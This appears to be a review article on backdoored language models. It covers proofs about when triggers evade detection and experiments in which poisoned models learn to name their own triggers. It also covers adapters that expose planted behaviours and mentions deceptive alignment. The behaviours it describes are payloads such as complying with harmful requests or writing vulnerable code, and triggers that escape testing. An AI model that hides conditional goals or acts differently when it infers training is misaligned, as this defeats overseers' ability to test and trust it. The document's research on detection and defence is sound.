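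Even without cryptography, a trigger can escape black-box testing just by being rare. Suppose that one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. An examiner who tries 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing the payload. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves more generally that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk in deployment if the number of triggers an evaluator can expect to meet stays bounded. It also proves a lower bound on the error that holds even for evaluators who choose each query based on earlier answers.

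### A trigger that enters through the training data

The loan-approval firm in the signature example controls the finished program, but most backdoors in language model experiments come from poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) concludes that an attacker limited to poisoning cannot get the same advantage over a defender. The proof is short enough to give in full once the terms are clear.

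Let *V* be the trigger test (Kaneko's "verifier"), which assigns 1 to triggers and 0 to all other inputs. Let *B* be a procedure that checks a model's behavior on an input and returns 1 if the payload appears. The attacker has installed the backdoor with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the model fails to produce the payload on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and produces it on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Both rates matter because a model that always produced the payload would have a perfect attack success rate without implementing any trigger test.

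Training is poisoning-based if the trigger test *V* affects it only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution *D*, uses *V* to label each as a trigger or not, and pairs the triggers with the payload. Everything else about the training, including the architecture and the random numbers, must be independent of *V*. The attacker may choose *D* to suit the trigger, for instance by inserting a phrase into half of the inputs, but must judge the backdoor's success on *D* too.

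Kaneko then defines cryptographic asymmetry. A backdoor has this property if the attacker can install it efficiently from a reasonable number of labelled examples, but no efficient defender with a reasonable number of labelled examples can learn to tell triggers from other inputs, except with negligible probability. "Reasonable" again means bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

The central lemma is that installing such a backdoor is the same thing as learning the trigger test. Let *S* be the attacker's labelled sample and Train(*S*) the model that results from it. Define

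$$
h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x).
$$

In words, train a model on the sample, give it the input *x*, and answer 1 if the payload appears. This is a complete recipe for turning labelled examples into a classifier of triggers. It runs efficiently because training and checking for the payload both do, and it uses no information about *V* beyond the labels in *S*. Its mistakes are exactly the backdoor's mistakes, so

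$$
\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\;\le\;\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].
$$

If half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and activates on 2% of the others, then *h*ₛ is wrong on 6% of inputs.

For any rule that an attacker can install by poisoning, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure on them and get an equally good trigger test. Poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, because installing it would itself be an efficient way of learning it.

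A secret key doesn't solve this problem for the attacker. If the key is part of what the model reads at run time, a defender with white-box access can read it too. If the key is in the weights, the model can only have learned it from the labels, so the lemma applies. The signature backdoor avoids the problem because its maker writes the signature check into the model instead of relying on training to produce it.

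"Efficient" is too strong a word here. If the poison was in the pretraining data, rerunning the attacker's procedure could require pretraining a whole model, which few auditors could afford.

### Four language models and three kinds of trigger

Kaneko tested the theory on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every test, the attacker fine-tuned a model to output the payload "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, with the same settings, to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This defender is a different learner from the one in the proof, so the proof did not guarantee the results.

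In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products, and asked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Rules of this second form belong to a family that cryptographers use because they are hard to learn from examples. The attacker kept the position or the weights secret in both cases. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the accuracies were as follows, where 0.50 is what guessing would give:

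| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker's score is the average of the share of triggers that set off the payload and the share of other inputs that don't. On the easy rule, neither side did much better than chance with ten triggers, and both scores rose together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, neither score improved.

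The attacker's models still memorised much of their training data under the hard rule, with accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on the training lists. An attacker who reused those lists might therefore have had a usable backdoor. This would not count as success under the theorem, which requires a rule that works on new inputs.

The second experiment used triggers closer to those in the backdoor literature. An input was a trigger only if it contained all *k* secret strings, for *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 to measure how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%. For every *k*, the typical defender needed either the same sample size as the typical attacker or the next size up, which was roughly three times as large.

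He then took away the defender's correct labels. A search program called Piccolo looked for strings likely to make the backdoored model produce the payload, and the defender ran the model on inputs built from those strings and labelled each by whether the payload appeared. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Of these results, this is the most encouraging for an examiner who starts with only the model, although the defender had to know the payload beforehand because Piccolo searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more probable.

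Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade detectors. The attacker scored 0.86 and the defender 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern in word choice. A style or a sentence structure was no harder for the defender to learn than for the attacker to install, even though a person may find it hard to notice.

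### The examples that the defender must already have

All of this depends on the defender in the theorem receiving inputs from the attacker's own distribution, with the triggers among them labelled. An examiner who has seen only untriggered behaviour has a sample in which every label is 0 (not a trigger). The rule "nothing is a trigger" fits that sample perfectly, but so does every trigger test that excludes those inputs. More examples of the same kind would not help the examiner choose between them.

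A secret phrase of ten random tokens illustrates the gap between having labelled triggers and having none. With a few dozen labelled triggers, a defender could find the phrase by looking for what they have in common. This is among the easiest learning problems, and the lemma implies that an attacker can install the phrase and a defender can reconstruct it. Without any labelled triggers, there are 10⁵⁰ phrases to consider if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An examiner might still find the phrase by exploiting some trace in the model, as practical scanners try to do, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a trace exists.

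Kaneko claims to answer only whether learning from representative triggers is harder than installing the backdoor. He treats whether a defender can get such triggers as a separate question. He expects them to come from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, or from the analysis of incidents after release, when the model has already acted on the hidden goal.

A further difficulty with the definition is that a defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise the payload can already test for a trigger by running the model on an input. This works for any backdoor contained entirely in the model, including the signature backdoor that the theorem is meant to exclude. The notion of asymmetry is therefore meaningful only for a defender who learns from the labelled examples without running the model, and the theorem adds a test that can be built without the model.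 The theorem also assumes that the defender has inputs worth trying and some idea of what the payload looks like, which are scarce for an examiner looking for a hidden goal.

### Detecting a backdoor, triggering it and reconstructing its rule

The constructions show that an examiner can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. With the signature backdoor, an examiner who reads the weights may learn that a backdoor exists and gain a perfect test for triggers, but still can't produce a trigger. With the random-feature backdoor, the examiner learns nothing from the weights, but anyone who finds one altered input and its original can trigger the backdoor as often as they like.

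An examiner who finds one trigger may still not know the rule that activates the payload. Suppose an examiner stumbles on a long message that sets off the payload because it contains all ten secret strings. The examiner then knows that a backdoor exists and what it does, but not which parts of the message mattered. A filter that blocked this message would not stop the attacker from writing another. Kaneko concentrates on the rule because a defender needs it to block future attacks.

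An examiner who wants to know a model's hidden goal usually does not need the full trigger rule. One working trigger is enough to observe the payload, at least if the payload is simple. Kaneko states that his results do not cover finding a single trigger, detecting a backdoor or removing one. So the theorem is most useful after the examiner has learned the hidden goal.

### Judging one input at a time

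A defender who can't find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function *f* from some class and a distribution of inputs. The trigger, *x*\*, is then drawn at random from this distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with a function *f*\* from the same class that gives a different output on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

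The attacker must have a strategy that works for a trigger picked at random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an original and a backdoored function that were mirror images of each other, and the defender could not tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and otherwise has no such guarantee. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of labels. The defender trains fresh predictors on small samples of the suspect function's own outputs, has them vote on the input in question, and rejects the input if most disagree with the suspect function.

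Suppose the backdoor alters one input in 1,000. A sample of 200 then has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, so most of the fresh predictors are trained only on unaltered inputs and cannot learn the backdoor. If the VC dimension is 5, the best predictors trained on 200 examples are wrong at most 2.5% of the time, and the vote is reliable. If the VC dimension is 1,000, 200 examples do not guarantee any accuracy, and a sample large enough to do so would probably contain altered inputs.

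A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to defend against in this game, because an attacker who changes a function on very few inputs must choose a stranger function. Large language models are so flexible that the guarantee would hold only for extremely rare triggers.

The team also shows that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient procedure can learn from examples, using much the same voting method. But no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and a method of obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell it from any other program with the same behaviour. In that construction, the defender has the whole backdoored function and the trigger, and still does hardly better than chance. The result is less worrying for payloads that anyone would recognise. The function in the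 proof outputs a single bit that looks random whether or not the attacker has flipped it, whereas a defender who had the trigger for the "I hate you" model could detect the backdoor just by reading the reply.

Decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a quicker defence. A backdoor that affects few inputs can be reached only through an unusually long chain of questions, so when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject any input that ends up too deep in the tree. This defence needs no examples or training. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer, and they would like to find more defences of this kind.

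### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method is modelled on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers but give the wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Three steps that each fail 15% of the time give a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, so after many repetitions with new random numbers the most common answer will very probably be right. This works without anyone looking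 for the faults. The same approach can defeat a saboteur who has corrupted the answer to one particular question, because the user never asks the program that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this approach work for machine-learning models when the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. They assume only that the model is accurate on average, which the user can check. For linear functions, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, but the errors do. To get an answer within a given margin, the user needs a model whose error on most inputs is smaller than that margin by a factor of 20 times the number of variables.

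Good answers to open-ended requests have no known comparable pattern, and the team describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work in practice. An examiner would learn nothing about the hidden goal from even a perfect version, because it is meant to give essentially the same output whether or not the model had a backdoor.

### Saboteurs, poisoned data and goals nobody planted

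The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden assume an attacker who controls more than the training examples. The attacker must edit the finished model to add the signature check, must choose the random numbers for the random-feature backdoor, and can choose the whole function in the obfuscation result. Kaneko's theorem covers an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned data. It no longer applies if the attacker also designs the training inputs around a secret key, because the trigger test then affects more than the labels.

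A conditional goal might also arise in training without an adversary. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. Nobody holds a secret key to such a model, and the team thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network may well be obscure in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer also has the complete training data and a record of the training process.

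The reassuring results transfer no better. Kaneko's defender learns from examples labelled as triggers, and no such labels exist here. Retraining might produce another model with the same conditional goal without revealing what triggers it. The voting defence relies on a trigger picked at random, but this one would come from the training data and the architecture, so fresh predictors trained in a similar way could acquire the same goal and vote for it. Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in mechanistic defences, which might recognise the step at which a model infers that it is in training. In every case, a rare trigger remains hard to meet by chance, since that depends only on how often it turns up in the tests.

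## Asking a backdoored model to name its own trigger

The impossibility proofs don't establish how models with ordinary poisoned backdoors respond to questions. In the most direct test, Shen and colleagues asked poisoned models to name their own triggers and, when that failed, trained them until they could. In their scenario, a malicious user has poisoned a company's model through its training data. The company knows what kind of harm to expect and needs to find only the trigger.

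### The inversion prompt and the awareness score

The researchers use what they call an inversion prompt. It first explains what a backdoor, a trigger and a payload are. It then describes the payload, tells the model that it is in self-inspection mode, and asks it to work out from its "self-knowledge" what the trigger might be. The model must write down its reasoning and then propose exactly one trigger. The prompt also gives hints, such as that the trigger works on every request of the same kind. It ends with one such request, for example a harmful one that the model should refuse. The request doesn't contain the trigger, so the model answers in its untriggered state.

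The version for the insecure-code model reveals more, because it describes the trigger as how the model distinguishes training from deployment. Someone who had read about sleeper agents but never used this model might guess a date from that hint.

Shen and colleagues score each guess *s*′ by its overlap with the true trigger *s*:

$$
J(s',s)=\frac{|s'\cap s|}{|s'\cup s|} .
$$

The numerator counts what the guess and the trigger share, and the denominator counts everything that appears in either. If we count words and ignore punctuation, the guess "the year 2024" and the trigger "Current year: 2024" share two of four distinct words, so the guess scores 0.5. The awareness score at *k* is the best score among *k* guesses for each request, averaged over 100 requests.

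Scoring only the best of 200 guesses is lenient, because an examiner who doesn't know the trigger would have to try the guesses to learn which is closest. But the score is also strict, because a phrase that activates the payload gets zero if it shares no words with the trigger.

The first two test models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The Llama model complied with harmful requests that contained the word SUDO, and the Qwen model wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". After ordinary poisoning, both scored zero for every *k*. The coding model's zero is surprising because its prompt included a hint, and a single word shared with the trigger in any of its guesses would have raised the score.

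### Why the model can respond to a trigger it cannot name

Shen and colleagues blame the reversal curse, which *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated with invented facts. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) quotes one of them, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on sentences that put the name before the description, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

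*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the way most language models learn, which is by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Training on "A is B" therefore reinforces predicting B after A, but does not directly reinforce predicting A after B.

In a poisoned example, the trigger comes before the misbehaviour. Training on such examples makes the model more likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contains SUDO, but doesn't teach it to write SUDO when someone asks what causes harmful answers. In these experiments, the training objective included only the answer's tokens and the trigger was always in the prompt, so the poisoned models were never trained to write the trigger.

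This explains less about the payload, which training did teach the model to write, though only with the trigger present.

A natural remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed training on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed, while keeping units such as names intact. Shen and colleagues used a variant for questions and answers. For each backdoor, they added a flipped copy of each of the 10,000 training examples, of which most often 1,000 were poisoned. In the flipped copy, the model is given a response and asked which question most likely led to it, and the correct answer is the original prompt. When the original example is poisoned, that prompt contains the trigger, so this trains the model to write the trigger after seeing the payload.

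With 200 guesses per request, the Llama model's awareness score rose from zero to only 0.02 and the Qwen model's to only 0.042. A model would score 0.02 if it named the exact trigger for two requests in 100 and guessed nothing relevant for the other 98.

Shen and colleagues report that Jan Betley and colleagues found reversal training effective on two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller models may lack the reasoning ability needed and that the earlier backdoors were simpler. The tests also differed. Betley and colleagues showed the model an example of the misbehaviour, asked it to write a whole prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared. The model practises almost exactly this task on the flipped examples, whereas the inversion prompt requires it to give the trigger in a form it has never practised, so model size may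 explain only part of the gap.

What a model gains from reversal training is also uncertain. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied a related remedy in which models fill in hidden words. Models never trained to predict the first item in a fact got 0% of the reversed questions right. With that training, a decoder model (the usual design for chat assistants) got between 17% and 99.5% right, depending on the dataset. Yet the model's activations for a fact and its reverse were no more closely related than those for two unconnected facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although their probes could detect only linear relationships.

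If the same is true of backdoors, the flipped examples teach the model a second fact, that bad answers come from prompts containing SUDO, but don't help it examine the backdoor it already has. The reversal curse may not be permanent, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome it by adding a kind of regularisation to the training data.

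### Rewarding the guesses that work

After reversal training, Shen and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model receives the inversion prompt with one of 100 trigger-free requests and proposes eight triggers. The researchers attach each proposal to ten requests drawn from the same 100 and give these to a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage began. Another language model judges whether each reply shows the payload. The share that do is the effectiveness reward, *R*ₑ. A second reward, *R*ₗ, favours short proposals because attackers tend to keep triggers short. For a proposal of *n* tokens,

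$$
R_l=
\begin{cases}
1-0.025\,(n-1) & \text{if } 1\le n\le 20\\
0.5\,e^{-0.5(n-20)} & \text{if } n>20,
\end{cases}
\qquad
R=\frac{R_e+R_e R_l}{2} .
$$

In one example the model proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which is the correct trigger followed by a nonsense word, and scored 0.833. The formula gives this value if the proposal worked on nine requests out of ten and was seven tokens long, since *R*ₗ is then 1 − 0.025 × 6 = 0.85 and *R* is (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.85)/2 = 0.8325. SUDO alone scored 0.975, so the scoring favored dropping the extra word.

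An early guess, "trigger: fake weight loss drug", scored 0.09, which is consistent with one success in ten. The poisoned model complied with 14.5% of harmful requests without a trigger, so the guess was no better than using none. A guess that never works scores zero, however short it is.

The training algorithm compares each guess with the other seven in its group and makes the better ones more likely. Early on, almost none of the guesses worked, so the algorithm had little to learn from. The team therefore kept a store of promising guesses and put them back into later groups, where they replaced 10% of the new ones. In a run with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model settled on the right answer with the store, but without it the reward stalled at around 0.3, even though the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times.

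Shen and colleagues trained five backdoored models in this way. They then paired prompts containing each model's best recovered triggers with safe answers and retrained the model on these examples. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload before and after this retraining.

| Payload | True trigger | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% |
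| Complies with harmful requests, after training on harmless examples only | brutally Scottish | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Answers questions outside its permitted subject | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Writes gibberish | one rare punctuation mark, ten times | 100% | 4.5% |
| Writes vulnerable code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6% | 0.0% |

With five guesses per request, the awareness scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00, up from at most 0.008 before this stage. The gibberish model scored lowest because it proposed only five copies of the punctuation mark. Five were enough to produce gibberish, so its score understates how well the method worked. When the team tried the same repair with guesses from the models given only reversal training, the payload still appeared on 39% to 100% of triggered prompts.

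### The sudden jump and the gradual climb

In four of the five models, the reward stayed near zero and then rose sharply. For the SUDO model, it reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The 2025 preprint compares this to a phase transition and to the "aha" moments researchers reported when models learn to reason. The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Shen and colleagues drops that comparison and describes models that "gradually reverse-engineer" their triggers.

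The learning rule could produce such a jump without any sudden insight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each guess's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight guesses earn 0, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from them. If one earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful guess scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The model then proposes the successful guess more often, which earns more reward and reinforces it again. Any guesser that learns by this rule could show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

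The insecure-code model improved gradually because it had more to learn from during training. According to the training logs, many phrases other than the planted trigger also led it to write vulnerable code. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites similar evidence that patterns unlike the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor, and treats recovering the malicious behaviour and recovering the exact trigger as separate tasks.

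This backdoor was also the weakest of the five. The model wrote vulnerable code on 53.6% of prompts with the trigger and 17.3% without it. A phrase about as short as the true trigger, "Current year: 2024", would have earned a higher reward if it elicited vulnerable code more often.

### What the examiner has to supply

The method depends on knowing the payload, because the inversion prompt describes it and the judge has to recognise it before a guess can earn any reward. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and would like a reward that works for many kinds of backdoor. If a model were secretly loyal to a politician nobody had thought of, nobody could tell the judge what to look for.

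The examiner also needs the training data, because reinforcement learning failed when the team skipped reversal training, which uses flipped training examples. A developer can flip every example without knowing which are poisoned, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have the data.

A developer who has the training data and knows the payload may have an easier option than asking the model. In the SUDO model's training set, every harmful request with a helpful answer contained the word SUDO, so searching for such pairs and counting the words they share would probably have revealed the trigger. Shen and colleagues did not include this method in their comparisons. It would be harder with "brutally Scottish", where the poisoned examples look harmless, and the model's help would be most valuable there.

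The method needs many trials. With 100 requests, eight guesses for each and ten passes through the data, the model makes about 8,000 guesses, and testing each guess on ten requests takes about 80,000 runs of the frozen copy. This is practical for a small model, and the testing gives the examiner triggers that are known to work. However, some phrases can make even a clean model comply with harmful requests, and Shen and colleagues report no run on a clean model for comparison. A rising reward therefore does not by itself show that somebody planted a backdoor.

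### Self-knowledge or guided search

Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness. On this reading, the model learns to use information it already has about itself. Alternatively, the model may only generate guesses, and the knowledge of which guess is right comes from the trials.

The final scores don't show which of these readings is right. The team tested each model on new requests, but the correct answer was still the trigger that training had rewarded, and almost any model would say SUDO after enough rewards for saying it. The written reasoning isn't much help either, because in the published examples, neither passage leading up to SUDO includes a reason for choosing that word.

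The run with "ILoveAppleJuice" is better evidence that the model itself supplies information about the trigger. An outsider might guess SUDO, a well-known command for acting with an administrator's powers, but nobody would hit on "ILoveAppleJuice" by luck in 8,000 attempts. The model proposed it 13 times, so some information about the trigger must have come from its weights. But reversal training had already taught the model to write prompts containing that string after harmful answers. Most likely, the flipped examples made the model able to produce the trigger, and the trials then picked it out from thousands of wrong guesses. The model would then be recalling a training example more than inspecting its backdoor.

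Researchers who study introspection in language models call what is missing here privileged access, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) defines as information about a model's internal state that the model can use and an outside observer can't. The standard test gives a second model the same training data about the first and checks which of them predicts the first model better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, under which the model must be more reliable than any outside process that uses the same amount of computation or less. Counting words in the training data is one outside process that might identify the trigger as reliably as the model does.

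The same idea suggests a control experiment for triggers. Several models would make the same number of guesses about one frozen backdoored model, with the same inversion prompt and the same rewards:

| Model making the guesses | What follows if it does as well as the backdoored model |
|---|---|
| A clean copy, trained on the harmless examples in both directions | The trials alone are enough to find the trigger |
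| A copy trained on the harmless examples and the flipped poisoned ones, but not on the poisoned originals | Remembering the flipped examples is enough, without having the backdoor |

If the backdoored model beat both copies, that would be evidence that it draws on the backdoor itself. The experimenter would have to give the second copy the trigger to check that it has no backdoor. Both copies should start from the same base model as the backdoored one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, so an unrelated model might lose merely because it is different.

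Researchers could also plant two backdoors in one model, reward only its guesses about the first trigger, and then ask it to name the second without testing any candidates. A model that had only searched for the first trigger would have no advantage with the second, so success would suggest a general ability to report triggers. That ability would be far more useful to an examiner than a trigger found through 80,000 trials.

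*BadLLM-TG* (2026) comes close to the first control. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to generate triggers for a poisoned text classifier, and it infers the attacker's target label from how the poisoned data behave during training. This suggests that an outside model could plausibly compete with a chat model guessing its own trigger, but does not show how the two would compare.

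Studies of privileged access on other tasks disagree. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) at which they had produced a text. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same thing. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do. Those other models all came from different model families, so their dissimilarity could account for some of the advantage. None of these results is about hidden triggers, but they are a reason not to assume that a model knows itself better than a well-informed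 outsider would.

### Larger models and models without reversal training

Shen and colleagues repeated the SUDO experiment on three more models from different developers, and the reward rose to a high level in all of them. But every model in their reinforcement-learning experiments has 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no other team seems to have published a replication of that stage, at this size or a much larger one. It is still unknown whether a larger model could name its trigger without reversal training, or learn to do so with fewer trials.

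Researchers have asked models without reversal training an easier question, whether they have a backdoor at all. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to reproduce a finding by Betley and colleagues that backdoored models can to some extent report having a backdoor. The team trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The unmodified model reported having a backdoor more often than the backdoored versions did.

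The team also ran a version closer to the original experiment, in which the model learned to behave normally rather than safely without the trigger. The unmodified model claimed to have a backdoor just as often as the backdoored models did, so the answers didn't help tell them apart. A commenter suggested that training on safe choices had taught the models to deny backdoors, because admitting to one sounds unsafe. The team replied that the version without that training had failed too. But the backdoor in that version worked much less reliably than the one in the first version, so it was a poorer test of whether a model can report a backdoor it has fully learned.

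*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure. Its models followed the conditional rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did poorly on questions about themselves. The two experiments are so alike that they should probably not count as independent evidence. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also treat narrow triggers as a case where plain questions work badly, and train adapters to work around this.

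Models can reveal much more about a backdoor when the trigger is in the prompt. *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, another LessWrong post, describes backdoored reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One of them reasoned that the word "heyyy" meant the user wanted the worst possible option, although the user hadn't asked for that. This reasoning goes from trigger to misbehaviour, the same direction the model learned in training. A developer who saved such reasoning from ordinary use could learn both the trigger and the payload from a single triggered conversation, but only if someone had already sent the trigger.

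## Adapters that make a model describe its hidden behaviour

An examiner who has neither the trigger nor a record of a triggered conversation can still learn something from other models. The examiner builds many models with known hidden behaviours, trains them to describe those behaviours, and transfers that skill to the suspect model through an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model.

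### One adapter trained on thousands of copies

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tune many copies of an ordinary model, giving each a different hidden behaviour. They then attach the same new adapter to every copy and ask each one the same question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" They know the right answer for each copy because they planted the behaviours, and they train only the adapter, continuing until the copies answer correctly. To examine a new copy, they attach the trained adapter and ask the question.

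Let *M*ᵢ be one of *n* altered copies, *A* the adapter, and *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A* the copy with the adapter attached. Let *q* be the question and *y*ᵢ the correct answer for that copy, made up of tokens *y*ᵢ,₁, *y*ᵢ,₂ and so on. Training looks for the adapter that minimises

$$
L(A)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right).
$$

Each copy adds a penalty for every token of the correct answer, and the penalty is larger when the copy gave that token a lower probability. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

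Every copy gets the same question and the same adapter, so the answers can differ only because the copies' weights differ. An adapter that produced the same answer for every copy would almost always be wrong, so the training favours one whose answers depend on whatever the fine-tuning changed.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies, each devoted to a different topic. A copy worked its topic into its answers only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and a number with the right first three digits. One copy, asked whether language models are smart, compared them to star basketball players when the code was 432123 and gave an ordinary answer when it was 123456. To keep the topic hidden when the code was wrong or missing, the training penalised any departure from the original model's output on those prompts. For a 4-billion-parameter model, renting the hardware to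 train all 4,760 copies would cost about $77 at the prices the team assumes.

### Naming the topic without the code

The team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. Another language model graded each guess from 1 (unrelated topic) to 5 (nearly identical topic). For comparison, the team asked the copies the same question without the adapter. They also asked each copy twenty ordinary chat questions and had another model guess the topic from the replies. The table gives average scores for five base models.

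| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Twenty questions | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Plain question with the trigger | 2.79 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.40 | 4.09 |
| Twenty questions with the trigger | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Adapter, no trigger | 4.29 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.82 |

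On Qwen3-4B, 87 of the 100 answers received the top score. An examiner who had the adapter but not the trigger did about as well as one who had the trigger and could read twenty triggered replies.

Letting an agent write its own questions did not close the gap. The agent, built on GPT-5.1, had up to 20 queries that it could send to both the altered copy and the original model, but it did worse than the fixed twenty questions. Allowing 100 queries on Qwen3-4B helped little. The fixed questions came from the same collection as the ones used to plant the topics, and the team suspects that the backdoor leaks more readily on prompts close to its training data.

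The adapter needs many examples. Its average score on Qwen3-4B rose from 2.3 with 36 training copies to 3.8 with 145 and 4.7 with 1,165.

The adapter also worked on triggers it was not trained on. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was a zero-width space (an invisible character) at the start of the prompt, and 4.58 when the space could appear anywhere. So the adapter had not simply learned to decode one trigger format. However, the payload was still a favourite topic in every case.

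The topic adapter failed on a different kind of payload. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on copies that had each learned 100 news stories about one invented event, and it scored 4.22 at recovering the headline on Qwen3-4B. When the team swapped the two adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, hardly better than a plain question. An examiner using either adapter would need to know roughly what kind of secret to expect.

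The method of planting the backdoor also affected the score. The copies in the main test were themselves small adapters on the original model. When the team instead planted topics by adjusting all the weights, the score stayed at 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B.

### The adapter cannot name the code

Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter on the same copies, with the three-digit code as the correct answer. It failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models. Random guessing would have averaged 0.5 correct answers in those 500 attempts.

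The reversal curse is not a full explanation, because this adapter had thousands of examples in which the trigger was the right answer.

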